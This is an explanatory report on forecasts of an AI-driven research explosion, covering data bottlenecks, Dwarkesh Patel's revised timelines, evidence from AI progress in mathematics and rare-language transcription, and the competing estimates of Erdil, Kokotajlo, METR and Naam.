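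**Examples of every job.** AI that is excellent at research would still know little about most workplaces. Forethought expects such AI to have invented a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. For each job, 1,000 workers could then record their screens and surroundings for four months, which would supply about 300 years of experience. The method would probably transfer to new kinds of work, as the transformer did from text to sound, images and robots. It is less certain that AI will find such an efficient method. Human learning shows that one is possible, but Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will become that efficient, and hopes that other approaches, such as learning during use, will.

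Companies may also refuse to share their data. In Forethought's example, three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches earn $1 each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, total profits rise to $9. If only two sell, total profits rise to $5, but the firm that held out takes $4. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less, so that firm would earn more by holding out.

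Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within the following year. Both figures are judgements and do not come from a fitted model.

### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel used to give more weight to the data problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that if human-like learners were close, training on checkable results was doomed. In June 2026 he still stressed that models need a lot of data, and said he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. He left open whether AI could automate AI research without learning as efficiently as people.

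Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the prize problem without those abilities.

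Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, which they can measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who said that most of the work was choosing good measures and building the data for them. He named several general tests, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He also noted that public training text had improved mainly through better filtering and machine-written text, and that AI researchers can work on both without being experts in other fields.

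That is a good answer for the first stage of training, but a weaker one for skills that companies now teach with expert examples. Patel also accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything.

### From proofs to rare languages

The evidence from mathematics does not carry over directly to a task such as transcribing a rare language. A computer can check a proof, so a system can make a million attempts and keep one that works. But no program can reliably tell whether a transcript is correct in Eloyi, a Nigerian language on which Meta's recogniser got a third of characters wrong. Agreement between recognisers is not proof, because they may make the same mistake, and a fluent transcript may still differ from what the speaker said.

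Research on *how to learn* a rare language is much easier to check. Researchers can take a language with thousands of transcribed hours, hide all but ten, and use the hidden hours to score each new method. Keren and colleagues did something similar when they withheld the transcripts of 32 languages, and AI could run thousands of such experiments. Progress in mathematics is therefore some evidence that methods for rare languages will improve quickly.

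The new method would still need recordings of Eloyi and speakers to transcribe a few of them. It might also work less well than the tests suggested, since widely spoken languages often have close relatives in the training data.

### Forecasts of a longer wait

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20%. He thinks there is too little evidence that AI could keep getting more out of a fixed amount of compute and data through many rounds of improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

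Erdil's own forecast has moved closer too. In 2025 Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu under a heading that put human-level AI another three decades away. Erdil has also told Epoch AI that he was too pessimistic about mathematics.

Other forecasters have revised their dates further after seeing measurements of research speed. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 and called the METR estimate "a big deal".

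In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that improvement to sustain itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that forecasts rely too much on tests a computer can mark. In OpenAI's data on real internal work, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This is a serious problem for Patel's argument, because AI would have to automate this kind of messy work inside an AI company.

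For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the video game store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.
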